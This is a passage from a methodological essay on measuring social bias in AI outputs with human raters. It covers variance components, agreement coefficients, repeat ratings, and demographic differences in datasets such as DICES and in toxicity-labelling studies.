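| Remainder | Everything else, including personal readings of one story and slips | It supports no claim until the researcher separates these |

If we count yes as 1 and no as 0, we can calculate how much each part contributes to the variance of the 60 labels:

| Case | Item | Group | Group-by-item | Individual rater and remainder |
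|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 60% | 16% | 24% | 0% |
| Two-way | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Mixed | 60% | 0% | 4% | 36% |

The 24% in the one-sided case arises because the gap between the groups varies by story, even though the disabled raters simply answer yes more readily than the others. When all six raters answer yes to a story, the groups cannot differ. The gap is zero on the six unanimous stories and 100 percentage points on the four disputed ones, and the calculation counts this variation as a group-by-item difference.

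Researchers avoid the problem by applying the sum to how strongly a story strikes a rater as stereotyping, which they can't observe directly. A rater answers yes when that impression passes a threshold. Lowering one group's threshold then changes only its answers to borderline stories, so a threshold difference can explain the whole one-sided pattern. It can't explain the two-way pattern, because the disabled raters would need a lower threshold than the others for two stories and a higher one for the other two.

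Even on this scale, a one-sided pattern may mislead. If all four disputed stories were about disability, the disabled raters might be stricter only on that subject. A general difference in threshold should also appear in borderline stories about religion or age, so the set needs to include some.

### Estimating the parts from real ratings

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted models of this kind to ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Of the study's 252 raters, 60 to 104 rated each conversation. The simplest model had one term for each conversation and one for each rater. Later models added race, gender, age and education, and then combinations of them.

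One conversation shows what a group-by-item difference could look like. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 25 white raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Yet across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference between most racial groups once they held other characteristics constant, so a general difference in threshold can't easily explain the gap. They suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the reply because of the history of racial violence in America.

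That is plausible, but they picked this conversation as an illustration. If race made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one in 40 conversations that divided the panel this evenly. A set of several hundred conversations could easily contain a few such gaps by chance. Showing that the gaps are real requires a model with a term that lets the effect of race vary between conversations, and the variation has to be larger than chance would produce. Homan and colleagues describe such a term, but the main models they report use a coarser one, which lets the effect of race depend on how severe experts judged the conversation to be.

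Few studies have enough raters from each group to make a separate estimate for every group on every output. A coarser analysis, based on features that many outputs share, needs far fewer raters per output. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of ratings of harmful language, tests interactions between up to 19 characteristics of the raters and more than 300 features of the texts. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) uses the meaning of the text in a similar way, with 44,813 ratings of comments about people of color. White raters gave slightly higher hate-speech scores on average, and the kinds of content that went with a high score also differed between white raters and raters of color. Comparing only the averages would have shown the small difference in how strict the groups were but missed the difference in what they objected to.

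Exam designers have worked on the same problem for longer. They call a group-by-item difference "differential item functioning" and look for it by comparing people from different groups who ought to get the same result. A bias study could similarly match disabled raters with other raters who answer yes about equally often overall, and check whether the matched raters still disagree about Maya. Graziotin (2020) notes in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* that finding such a difference doesn't necessarily mean the item is biased, only that it behaves unexpectedly. A biased exam question is unfair to the people answering it, but the claim about Maya is that a story is unfair to the people it describes, which is even further from what the statistic measures.

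Some models simplify the separation by assuming that groups are uniform. *NUTMEG* (2025) gives each group its own correct label for each item and estimates how often each rater supplies that label instead of answering carelessly. This keeps a minority group's view from being lost in the majority's, but it still assumes one correct category within each group. If one disabled rater honestly finds the Maya story charming and the other two don't, the model can only treat the odd answer as careless. *NUTMEG* acknowledges that real groups probably vary more than this.

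### Ambiguity shows up as spread

An ambiguous text leaves an unusually large remainder for that item because the sum has no part for ambiguity. The item's own part moves everyone's rating in the same direction, so it can't account for a text that pushes different people's ratings in different directions.

On a rating scale, stories with the same average can differ in how much raters disagree. If six raters all give a story 3 out of 5 for harm, the variance is zero. If three give it 1 and three give it 5, the average is still 3 but the variance is 4. Yes-or-no labels cannot show this difference, because the share of yeses determines the variance. A story with 50% yeses has the largest possible variance whether it is ambiguous, mildly stereotyping or confusing.

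Wide spread across a whole panel isn't enough to show ambiguity either. The four disputed stories have the same overall spread in all three cases, but in the one-sided and two-way cases the members of each group agree with one another. People in the same group disagree about the same story only in the mixed case, as Baden and colleagues' account of ambiguity would predict. Wide spread within every group is therefore the sign of ambiguity. Most statistical models of ratings assume that the remainder is equally large for all items, so a researcher has to let it vary between items to detect this pattern.

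Labels can also vary widely when each person has settled on one answer. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let people choose several labels when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. They chose only one in 83% of their responses, so much of the variation came from disagreement between people rather than indecision.

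### Asking the same person twice

A rater who calls the Maya story harmless may mean it, or may have been tired and missed the last sentence. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for a rater's stable interpretation of an item and for noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Both are specific to one rater and one item, so no statistical method can separate them if each rater rates each item only once.

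Suppose a story divides a large panel in half, either because half the raters are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other, or because everyone is guessing. In both cases, two raters chosen at random will agree about half the time. But if the researcher asks again some months later, the certain raters will all repeat their answers, while about half of the guessers will change theirs.

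This works for less extreme cases too. If each rater has their own probability of answering yes to a story, then:

agreement with oneself − agreement with another rater = 2 × the variance of those probabilities

The variance measures how much stable readings differ from person to person. For the certain raters, the variance is 0.25 and the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the guessers, both are zero. If the researcher calculates the variance separately within each group, differences between groups don't inflate it.

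In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people scored ambiguous pictures of events and then scored them again five months later. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.788, while different people's scores correlated at 0.673. If we treat these correlations roughly as shares of the variance, about 67% was common to everyone, 12% was stable but personal, and 21% was noise. Nearly two thirds of the apparent disagreement between people would then have been inconsistency within them. Social bias may be different, since people hold firmer views about prejudice than about ambiguous pictures, but confirming this would require asking the same people to rate the same outputs twice.

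*Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of research in language technology, found that papers rarely report how far raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) examine self-agreement for hate speech in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, and point out that most work relies on labels being stable although people's judgments rarely are. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report in *Rating Roulette* that human self-agreement is missing from existing benchmarks for generated text.

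Automated judges are much easier to test because a researcher can run them again. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three language models three times each on a task that asks whether a summary is faithful to its source. Alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Turning off random sampling makes a model give the same labels every time, but all three models then matched human labels slightly less well than a majority vote over three ordinary runs did. Perfect self-agreement is therefore easy to produce in a model and is weak evidence about the quality of its labels.

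*VariErr NLI* (2024) used a different kind of repeat. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their choices. Later they judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Afterwards, fewer items still had more than one label, so *VariErr NLI* concluded that apparent differences of interpretation often conceal errors.

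When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, errors depended mostly on the item. In the same data, when they counted only labels that the rater later rejected, errors depended almost entirely on the rater, and ambiguous items had somewhat fewer of them. This fits the idea that an ambiguous item allows several readings that people will stand by. But there were only four raters, so the estimate of how much people differ is very rough, and they identified the ambiguous items partly from the same labels.

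When a rater changes an answer, the change can be part of a pattern rather than a slip. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the plot, then repeated the task twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert put the boundaries in similar places each time, but kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. Unfamiliarity with the categories can't explain the low agreement on labels, because the expert had written them. In two of the myths, the changes followed a pattern, with the expert tending to start the same plot function one step earlier or later than before.

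This is one person doing an unusual task, but it shows a limit of repeat ratings. If a rater calls the Maya story harmless in March and demeaning in June, the rater may have made a mistake one time, changed their mind, or found both readings reasonable all along. Asking twice shows that the answer is unstable. To find out why, the researcher has to ask the rater to explain both answers, or let them say from the start that either answer is reasonable.

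## How much disagreement follows social groups

Most rating studies collect three to five labels per item, too few to compare social groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection made for such comparisons. In its smaller part, DICES-350, 104 people of known race, gender and age all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations.

### What the DICES raters judged

In conversations of at most five turns, people tried to provoke a chatbot from Google's 2022 LaMDA project into unsafe replies. The chatbot predates every model now in wide use, so the ratings are better evidence about readers than about what current chatbots write.

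Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and race. They removed 19 who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The rest answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply in each conversation, four of them about "unfair bias". The dataset's documentation describes unfair bias as inciting hatred against an individual or group, which is much narrower than social bias. The Maya story incites no hatred, so a rater who found it demeaning could still answer no to all four questions.

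The published results don't separate those four questions from the others. A rater's overall label for a conversation was "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of the 16 questions. Two raters could therefore both label a conversation unsafe even if one objected to bias and the other to misinformation. The rule also magnifies mistakes, since a rater who wrongly answered yes to 2% of the questions would label about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe.

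Aroyo and colleagues also released a label that combines only the bias questions, so anyone can calculate agreement on bias alone. But their own results, like those of Prabhakaran and colleagues and Homan and colleagues, use the overall label. Those results are about safety in general, and quoting them as findings about social bias would be a mistake.

Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of them. On 30% of the conversations, the experts answered "unsafe" and the majority answered "safe", so people's work, as well as their race or gender, may affect their threshold for answering "unsafe".

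### Agreement within and between groups

Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated their Group Association Index, the ratio of within-group alpha to cross-kappa, for the DICES-350 raters.

| Group | Raters | Alpha within the group | Cross-kappa with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
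| White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither age nor gender alone produced a significant result. Combining race with gender produced more significant results than expected by chance, but only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests: the index for White men, which depends on nine people, and Latine women's agreement with everyone else.

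The differences between groups are also smaller than they may appear from the coefficients. About a third of all labels were "unsafe". If that share were the same in every group, and we ignore the few "unsure" answers, two Latine women would agree on about 66% of the conversations and two Asian women on about 59%, compared with 56% expected by chance.

Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the high agreement among White men to their strong preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the whole panel. A shared preference raises raw agreement, but it can't raise alpha on its own, because alpha's chance baseline accounts for it. However, a higher threshold for "unsafe" would lower White men's agreement with other raters, which is the index's other component.

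The group that appears most united depends on the measure. White raters agreed with each other less than most other groups did, as measured by alpha. But Aroyo and colleagues found that White raters agreed significantly more than the others when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. That share is not corrected for chance agreement, so a group that usually answers "safe" will score high on it.

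### Consistent raters and different readings

A group's index can be above 1 even if its members read the conversations the same way as everyone else. Suppose everyone on a panel has the same idea of what is unsafe, but some people work carefully and others often slip. The careful raters will agree with each other more than with the careless ones. If the careful raters happen to belong to one social group, that group's index will be above 1.

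Latine women had the highest agreement both with each other and with everyone else. Asian women were low on both. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that a group with an index below 1 contains subgroups that agree more with outsiders. That is possible, but nine people who answered inconsistently would produce much the same result. White men seem the most likely to have a distinct reading, since they agreed with each other more than most groups did and with other people slightly less than expected.

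Wong and colleagues correct for inconsistent raters by dividing the agreement between two groups by the geometric mean of the agreement within each group. Alpha was 0.187 among men and 0.160 among women, which gives a geometric mean of 0.173. Agreement between men and women was 0.175, so the ratio is 1.01. As far as these data can show, men and women found the same conversations unsafe, and they disagreed with each other about as much as they did among themselves.

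### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated the analysis on a much larger dataset, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 social media comments for offensiveness. Each comment had ratings from at least three people in each of eight world regions. The researchers counted a score of 3 or more out of 5 as offensive.

Region made more difference here than race had made in the American panel. In six of the eight regions, people agreed with each other significantly more than they agreed with everyone else. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe. The Indian cultural sphere (1.04) and the Sinosphere (1.00), the study's name for a region of Chinese cultural influence, showed almost no such pattern. Gender again made very little difference, with an index of 1.02 for women and 0.98 for men.

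The highest index in either dataset was 2.2, for people over 50 in the Sinosphere. Their agreement with each other (alpha 0.137) was about twice their agreement with people outside the group (cross-kappa 0.061), but both values are low and differ by only 0.076. A group with an alpha of 0.90 and a cross-kappa of 0.824 would have the same difference and an index of only 1.09.

The older Sinosphere raters' agreement with each other wasn't significantly high, but their agreement with everyone else was significantly low. If the remaining raters agreed among themselves at about 0.11, which is near the figure for both men and women, Wong and colleagues' correction gives about 0.5. That is far below the 1.01 for gender in the American data, and it suggests that older people in the Sinosphere did find different comments offensive.

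The next highest index, 2.17, is less trustworthy. It is for the 41 raters who identified as neither men nor women. Each person rated one of about 130 batches, each containing about 35 comments. If these 41 people were assigned to batches at random, only about six pairs of them would have rated the same comments.

### One truth per group

No social group in the American table reached an alpha of 0.25, and no region in the international data reached 0.15. Content analysts would reject all of these figures. Mixing raters from different backgrounds can't fully explain the low values, because they are almost as low among raters of the same race and gender.

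This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace the single correct label with one per group. Latine women were the most united group in the table, but under the same assumption about the share of "unsafe" labels, two of them would agree only 66% of the time. A group that split about 78 to 22 on every conversation would have that rate of agreement. With that split, using the majority's answer as the group's label would overrule two or three of the 12 women on each conversation.

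Reporting what "Black women" or "North Americans" think of an output therefore still assumes one correct category, but within each group. Reporting the share of each group that gave each answer would be more accurate. For the conversation about the lynching tree, the shares of Black and White raters who called the reply unsafe describe the difference without implying that the 30% of Black raters who did not call it unsafe were wrong about their own group's view.

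These data don't show how much of the disagreement within a group comes from firm differences of opinion and how much from slips, and combining 16 questions probably adds to both. Alpha for the four bias questions alone could be higher or lower than about 0.2.

### How much a rater's group adds

A group can differ from others on average even though most of its members can't be told apart from outsiders by their answers. Suppose 55% of disabled people and 45% of other people would call a certain story demeaning. If a study asked 5,000 people from each group, the gap would be ten times its standard error, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. But someone who guessed "yes" for every disabled rater and "no" for everyone else would be right only 55% of the time. With equal numbers in the two groups, disability would account for 1% of the variance in the labels.

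With 100 people from each group, the same gap would be only 1.4 times its standard error and would not be statistically significant. Significance depends heavily on the number of people in a study, but the share of variance doesn't, so a reader needs both.

The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual does from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing a rater's group helps predict that person's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 people gave to social media comments. In their basic program, a shared language model processed each comment, and a separate final layer for each rater learned that rater's habits from an average of about 22 labels.

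They then added a layer for each social group, so all women shared one layer, for example, and all men another. They did this separately for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. An extra layer might improve a program just by giving it more parameters to adjust, so they also trained a version after shuffling people among the groups.

Predictions were no better with real groups than with shuffled ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, predictions for women scored 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. None of the differences between versions was significant for any group.

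The experiment shows that group membership added nothing detectable to the information in each person's own labels, which the basic program already had. It doesn't show that the groups rated alike, because a person's labels already reflect any habits they share with their group. Orlikowski and colleagues didn't test race, and few of the comments were about the groups they compared. They expect group layers to help more with texts about the groups themselves, which studies of social bias usually use.

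Homan and colleagues found something similar in their models of safety ratings. The simplest model, which had no demographic terms, explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Adding interactions between race and the other characteristics left it at 60.4%.

The extra 1.6% doesn't measure how much demographics explain, because the term for each rater had already absorbed most of what that rater shares with a group, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' program. Homan and colleagues also report that the added characteristics explain 28% to 30% without the individual terms. But those characteristics include the phase of data collection, which was related to the largest differences in the ratings, and the last phase used different conversations with more unsafe replies. Demographics alone must therefore explain less than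 30%, but these figures don't show how much less.

The model did show differences between particular combinations of race and gender. The odds that an East Asian woman would call a conversation unsafe were less than half those for a White man, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so. Some other estimates are very uncertain. Indigenous raters without a college education had about three times the odds of White raters, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, and only ten of the 252 raters were Indigenous. The DICES-350 panel is part of this sample, so the two analyses don't independently confirm each other.

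### Significant effects and small ones

Results also vary with the task. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (2022), Biester, Sharma and colleagues compared men's and women's labels for the emotion in headlines, the sentiment of sentences, the similarity of words, and whether a speaker believes a statement. They used alpha to compare each rater's labels with the combined labels of men, of women and of everyone. None of these comparisons showed a significant gender difference. The only difference they found was that men chose intermediate labels such as "somewhat positive" more often than women when rating sentiment.

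None of these tasks is about harm, and only three men and three women rated the headlines, too few for a permutation test to detect much. Biester and colleagues warn against extending the result to other tasks or groups. Xu and Jurgens conclude from their survey that the effect of identity depends on the task and is more common when the subject is socially charged.

In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets. Six people had judged whether each tweet was sexist or about sexism. The rater's gender had no significant effect on the answer in a model with terms for individual tweets and raters. In a simpler model that treated every label as independent, women were very slightly more likely than men to answer yes, and the difference was highly significant.

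The article's summary gives the share of variance due to demographics as 8%, which is almost certainly wrong. The variance estimates are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual raters and 0.30 for language. A model of this type also has a fixed remainder of 3.29, which brings the total to 42.85. Tweets make up 79% of that total, raters 13%, language 1% and the remainder 8%. The 8% is therefore the remainder, and the calculation doesn't include demographics. These are shares of variance in the underlying impression that the model estimates from the yes-or-no labels, so they aren't directly comparable with an alpha.

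Mohammadi and colleagues report some large demographic effects, but these are hard to interpret separately. Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of White raters of answering yes, whereas raters living in Africa had only 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. Many people belong to both categories. Multiplying the two effects gives a Black rater in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a White rater in Europe, so the first figure alone would be very misleading about how that person is likely to answer.

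*Who and What?* shows that group differences can look more certain than they are when a statistical model has no term for each rater. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced a dataset of ratings by people who matched the US population in sex, age and race, and reported that raters' characteristics affected how offensive they found comments. When *Who and What?* reanalysed the offensiveness ratings with a term for each rater, no characteristic had a clear effect on its own.

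Each of the 262 raters labelled about 50 comments, so one harsh rater contributes about 50 harsh labels. A model without a term for each rater treats those labels as if they came from 50 people. If individual habits account for a tenth of the variation, 50 labels from one person carry only as much information about their group as eight or nine labels from different people.

Large recent studies still find significant differences between social groups. For *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) collected 28,775 annotations from 543 people in Britain and the United States. Raters read comments from YouTube, Reddit and Instagram and ticked which of ten social meanings, such as support, power or conflict, each one expressed. Men ticked an average of 1.83 meanings per comment and women 1.70. Men and women also differed in which meanings they chose (chi-square = 143, p <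 0.001).

These differences are very small. The raters ticked about 50,000 meanings, so a chi-square of 143 corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.05, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The test also treats all the labels as independent, although each rater gave dozens of them. Cercas Curry and colleagues call the effects modest, and found that the platform a comment came from mattered more than anything about the rater.

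They also conclude that people from the same demographic group agree more than the whole panel does. Their alphas give little support to this, because agreement is higher in some groups and lower in others, and most of the differences are tiny. For conflict in YouTube comments, alpha was 0.36 for the whole panel, 0.36 for women and 0.34 for men. For conflict on Reddit, it was 0.32 for the whole panel, 0.27 for women and 0.36 for men.

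Cercas Curry and colleagues prefer an average of Cohen's kappa over pairs of raters, which gives much higher values than alpha. For power in Instagram comments, the average kappa is 0.88 and alpha is 0.04. The two coefficients are usually close on the same labels, so the gap probably comes from how the average treats pairs of raters who labelled few of the same comments and never ticked "power". Counting such pairs as perfect agreement would produce a high average for any rare label.

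### Differences that depend on the text

Group averages can miss differences that appear only for some texts, so *Who and What?* also tested combinations of raters' characteristics and wording in its four datasets of harmful language. In the dataset where no characteristic had a clear effect on its own, two of these combinations did. Hateful words made little difference to younger raters' scores but raised scores more the older the rater was. The number of people's names in a comment also affected men's and women's scores differently.

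In the ratings from 21 countries, women seemed to give higher scores to comments with slurs about prostitution. This effect is closer to a group-by-item difference than to a threshold difference.

A group difference found in one panel of raters may not recur in another. *Who and What?* randomly divided its raters from 21 countries into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both, even though the comments and instructions were the same. Some of the others may be real but too weak to be detected in both halves, because the method deliberately shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero. Still, a researcher with only one of these halves, which had more than 2,000 people, could not have told which findings would recur.

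One result from another of the datasets was almost certainly an accident. Hindu raters appeared to react differently to comments with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters. *Who and What?* found that more Hindu raters had happened to receive such comments and had tended to find them harmless. DICES-350 avoids this problem because every rater rated every item.

Sirotkina analyzed about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults and also found that the social and political divisions in people's evaluations changed from one image to the next. A study that compares raters only by gender, or only by race, could therefore find no difference on an image that sharply divides people by party.

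Apart from the DICES conversations, the items in these studies are tweets, comments, headlines and images. Current chatbots are far less likely than social media users to produce slurs, so group differences in reactions to slurs may be weak evidence of how those groups would read the Maya story. Ratios of agreement would also be less stable for current chatbots, because alpha falls when most outputs are harmless. OpenAI's check of its automated judge involved a more recent model than DICES did and gave the same result for gender with male and female raters. But it compared average ratings, so it could have missed particular answers that men and women read differently.

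## When a group difference says something about the output

Suppose a much larger study repeats the Maya result. About 70% of disabled raters and 30% of other raters say that the story stereotypes disabled people, a second panel splits the same way, and disabled raters turn out to be no stricter than anyone else about other stories. So far the researchers have learned something about two groups of readers. To reach a conclusion about the story, they need an argument like this:

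1. The groups differ over this story, and another panel would differ in the same way.
2. The best explanation is something in the story that disabled readers are better placed to recognize, or a harm that falls on them and not on other readers.
3. The difference is therefore evidence that the story is socially biased.

Statistics can establish that the groups differ, but not why. The argument works only if other explanations of the gap do worse.

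The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same gap would appear for a harmless story. Suppose gaps this large appear for 60% of the stories that stereotype disabled people and 15% of the stories that don't. If one in ten of the model's stories about wheelchair users is stereotyped, the gap raises the probability that Maya's story is stereotyped from 10% to about 31%. That is a good reason to look at the story again, but most stories with such a gap would still be harmless. If disabled raters objected to every story with a wheelchair in it, the gap would be equally common for both kinds of story and would not be evidence of stereotyping.

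Nobody knows the real percentages, because measuring them would require a set of stories that everyone already agreed about. But researchers can roughly estimate the 15% by writing bland stories about wheelchair users and counting how often the groups disagree about them.

Recognizing a stereotype is different from being harmed by it. A disabled reader who has read dozens of stories like Maya's may know more about them than other readers do. But if the story makes disabled readers feel small and doesn't affect other readers, their reaction is part of what is wrong with it, as well as a sign that something is wrong. Hurt alone doesn't show bias, however. An accurate history of how institutions treated disabled people might upset disabled readers most, and it would be strange to call it biased for that reason.

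### Explanations that leave the story out

A general difference in threshold would produce gaps on borderline texts about any subject, so researchers can detect it with control items unrelated to the groups they are comparing. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) used 25,500 online news comments, of which 17,000 mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people and 8,500 were control items. They recruited three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. Each pool rated every comment five times for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion.

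Each pool called comments toxic that the other didn't, so a lower overall threshold in one pool can't explain the disagreement. One comment predicted sarcastically that people would call a gunman "mentally ill" instead of a terrorist because he was white. All five control raters but none of the five African American raters called it toxic. Another comment pointed out that a news story hadn't mentioned that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All five African American raters but no control raters called that one toxic. The African American raters may well have understood both comments better.

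But Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, and some large differences would occur by chance. If a tenth of the comments divided all raters evenly, whatever their group, any two pools would still give unanimous and opposite ratings to about five comments. The control items are more informative. The average ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments, and 71% of those comments mentioned an identity. The gap was therefore this large for roughly 13% of the comments about African American or LGBTQ people and 11% of the control items, so most of the large gaps probably had little to do with what the comments were about.

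Groups can also have different norms. Two raters may read a text the same way and disagree about whether it breaks the rule. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into hateful or stereotyped replies, required raters to explain their ratings in writing. Some thought a fictional story with stereotypes in it broke the rule and others didn't. Some blamed the user for tricking the model. *Antisemitic Messages?* (2023) offers a way to separate norms from reading. Its trained raters apply a published definition of antisemitism to tweets, and can tick a box to record that they personally disagree with the label it produces. If two groups give the same labels but tick the box at different rates, they differ over the definition and not over what the tweets mean.

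Raters may also have misread the text. *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content* (2019) describes a rater who labelled a tweet antisemitic when the tweet was calling out antisemitism. In a similar case from Goyal and colleagues, four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. The control raters may have read "fear for" as "fear of", or reacted to seeing "fear" and "gay" in one sentence. Written reasons from the raters would have shown which explanation was right.

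The most awkward rival explanation is that people who care about a cause tend to see neutral text as hostile to it. In a classic experiment, Stanford students watched American news coverage of a 1982 massacre of Palestinians by a Lebanese militia. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favor, and neutral students found it fairly balanced. The political scientist Marjorie Hershey (2022) describes a narrower pattern among Americans, in which partisans notice bias when a story plainly helps the other party but not when it helps their own. Disabled raters who have spent years objecting to how newspapers portray them might likewise see an insult in a story that contains none.

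There is limited evidence of this for hate speech. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared how people rated posts about their own group with how others rated the same posts. It found a mild tendency to "overestimate" hate against one's own group, though not in every group. Calling this overestimation assumes that the other raters were right, but the results would look the same if group members judged the posts correctly and everyone else missed some of the hate.

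Swapping the group in a story can help show why raters object to it. A researcher could rewrite the Maya story to be about a refugee whose brave smile makes her colleagues forget their small worries. If disabled raters object to that version too, they are recognizing a kind of story and not just defending their own group. If they object only to the original, the result is ambiguous, because they could be defending their group or may well be recognizing a stereotype that they know better than other raters do.

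Researchers can also check a complaint about a model by swapping names in the prompt. Non-binary participants in a study by Gaba and colleagues found some of ChatGPT's stories condescending. The researchers ran each of their 16 prompts ten times and counted "resilience" 21 times in the 40 stories about non-binary people and 27 times in the 40 about women, so the word was common in the non-binary stories but not specific to them. Being misgendered came up as a challenge 13 times in the non-binary stories, while the men's challenges were mostly about work. This difference supports the complaint that the non-binary stories dwell on identity, but readers still have to judge whether that is condescending.

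### What raters believe

Whether prejudice among raters is a rival explanation depends on which group is prejudiced. If the raters who call the story biased dislike the model's makers, or a group the story praises, their labels are weaker evidence. But prejudice against the people in the story among raters who say it isn't biased explains why they missed the bias, and so supports the claim that the story is biased.

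In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords. The raters then answered questions about seven attitudes, including empathy, support for offensive speech, respect for tradition, and racist beliefs, measured as denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities.

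Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist (r = −0.57), a correlation that accounts for about a third of the variation between raters. Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm found the posts more racist (r = 0.53). Black and white raters didn't differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, although Black raters found them slightly more offensive. Raters' opinions therefore predicted their ratings much better than their race did.

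But part of the correlation is close to a tautology, because one of the five posts read "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal", which is roughly the belief the scale measures. People who agree with the post will score high on the scale and won't call the post racist, since few people think their own opinions are racist. Sap and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, but the association looked weaker. That study used only one question per attitude, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

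Attitude scales can therefore show that differing beliefs account for a gap between social groups, but not which beliefs lead to the better reading of the output.

### A stereotype that only its targets know

Suppose a model writes this feedback after a job interview:

> Marcus impressed the whole panel. He was so articulate.

Suppose an output describes a Black speaker as "articulate." Most readers will take this as a compliment, but readers who know how often people have said it of Black speakers with surprise may not. If Black raters object and others don't, a good explanation is that Black raters are more likely to know this history. If that explanation is right, raters within each group who know the history should object more than those who don't.

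Knowledge questions can test that. *The Marley Hypothesis* (Nelson, Adams and Salter, 2013) asked Black and white American students about past racism, mixing real events with invented ones so that nobody could look well informed by saying yes to everything. White students were worse at telling the real events from the invented ones and also perceived less racism in the present, and the gap in knowledge statistically accounted for some of the gap in perception. But the Black and white students attended different universities. *Ignoring History, Denying Racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2018) found a similar result within one racially diverse university. *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser and colleagues, 2018) reported two attempts to repeat the finding elsewhere, neither of which found a significant gap in knowledge.

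Knowledge may explain racial differences in some places and not in others, which is a reason to measure it in each study. In the Marcus example, researchers could show raters a dozen compliments, only some of which people object to, and ask which objections they have heard.

People can know a code without belonging to the group it targets. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) studies dog whistles, phrases that have an ordinary meaning for the general public and an extra one for part of the audience. In politics, that part is usually the speaker's sympathizers, so a white supremacist might recognize a racist code word sooner than its targets.

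Another test is to show other raters a Black rater's written reasons for objecting to "articulate" and see whether they change their answers. To check whether they are just being polite, researchers should also show them an equally confident objection to a harmless sentence. If they change their answers about both, the result shows only that they are deferential.

### Dialect read as rudeness

Sometimes the group that objects more to an output knows less about how its language is used. A model asked to write a text message between two African American friends might include "You're a fool". According to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025), white readers may take that phrase as an insult, while in African American communities it is often banter. If white raters called the message demeaning and Black raters didn't, the gap would be evidence that the message was harmless.

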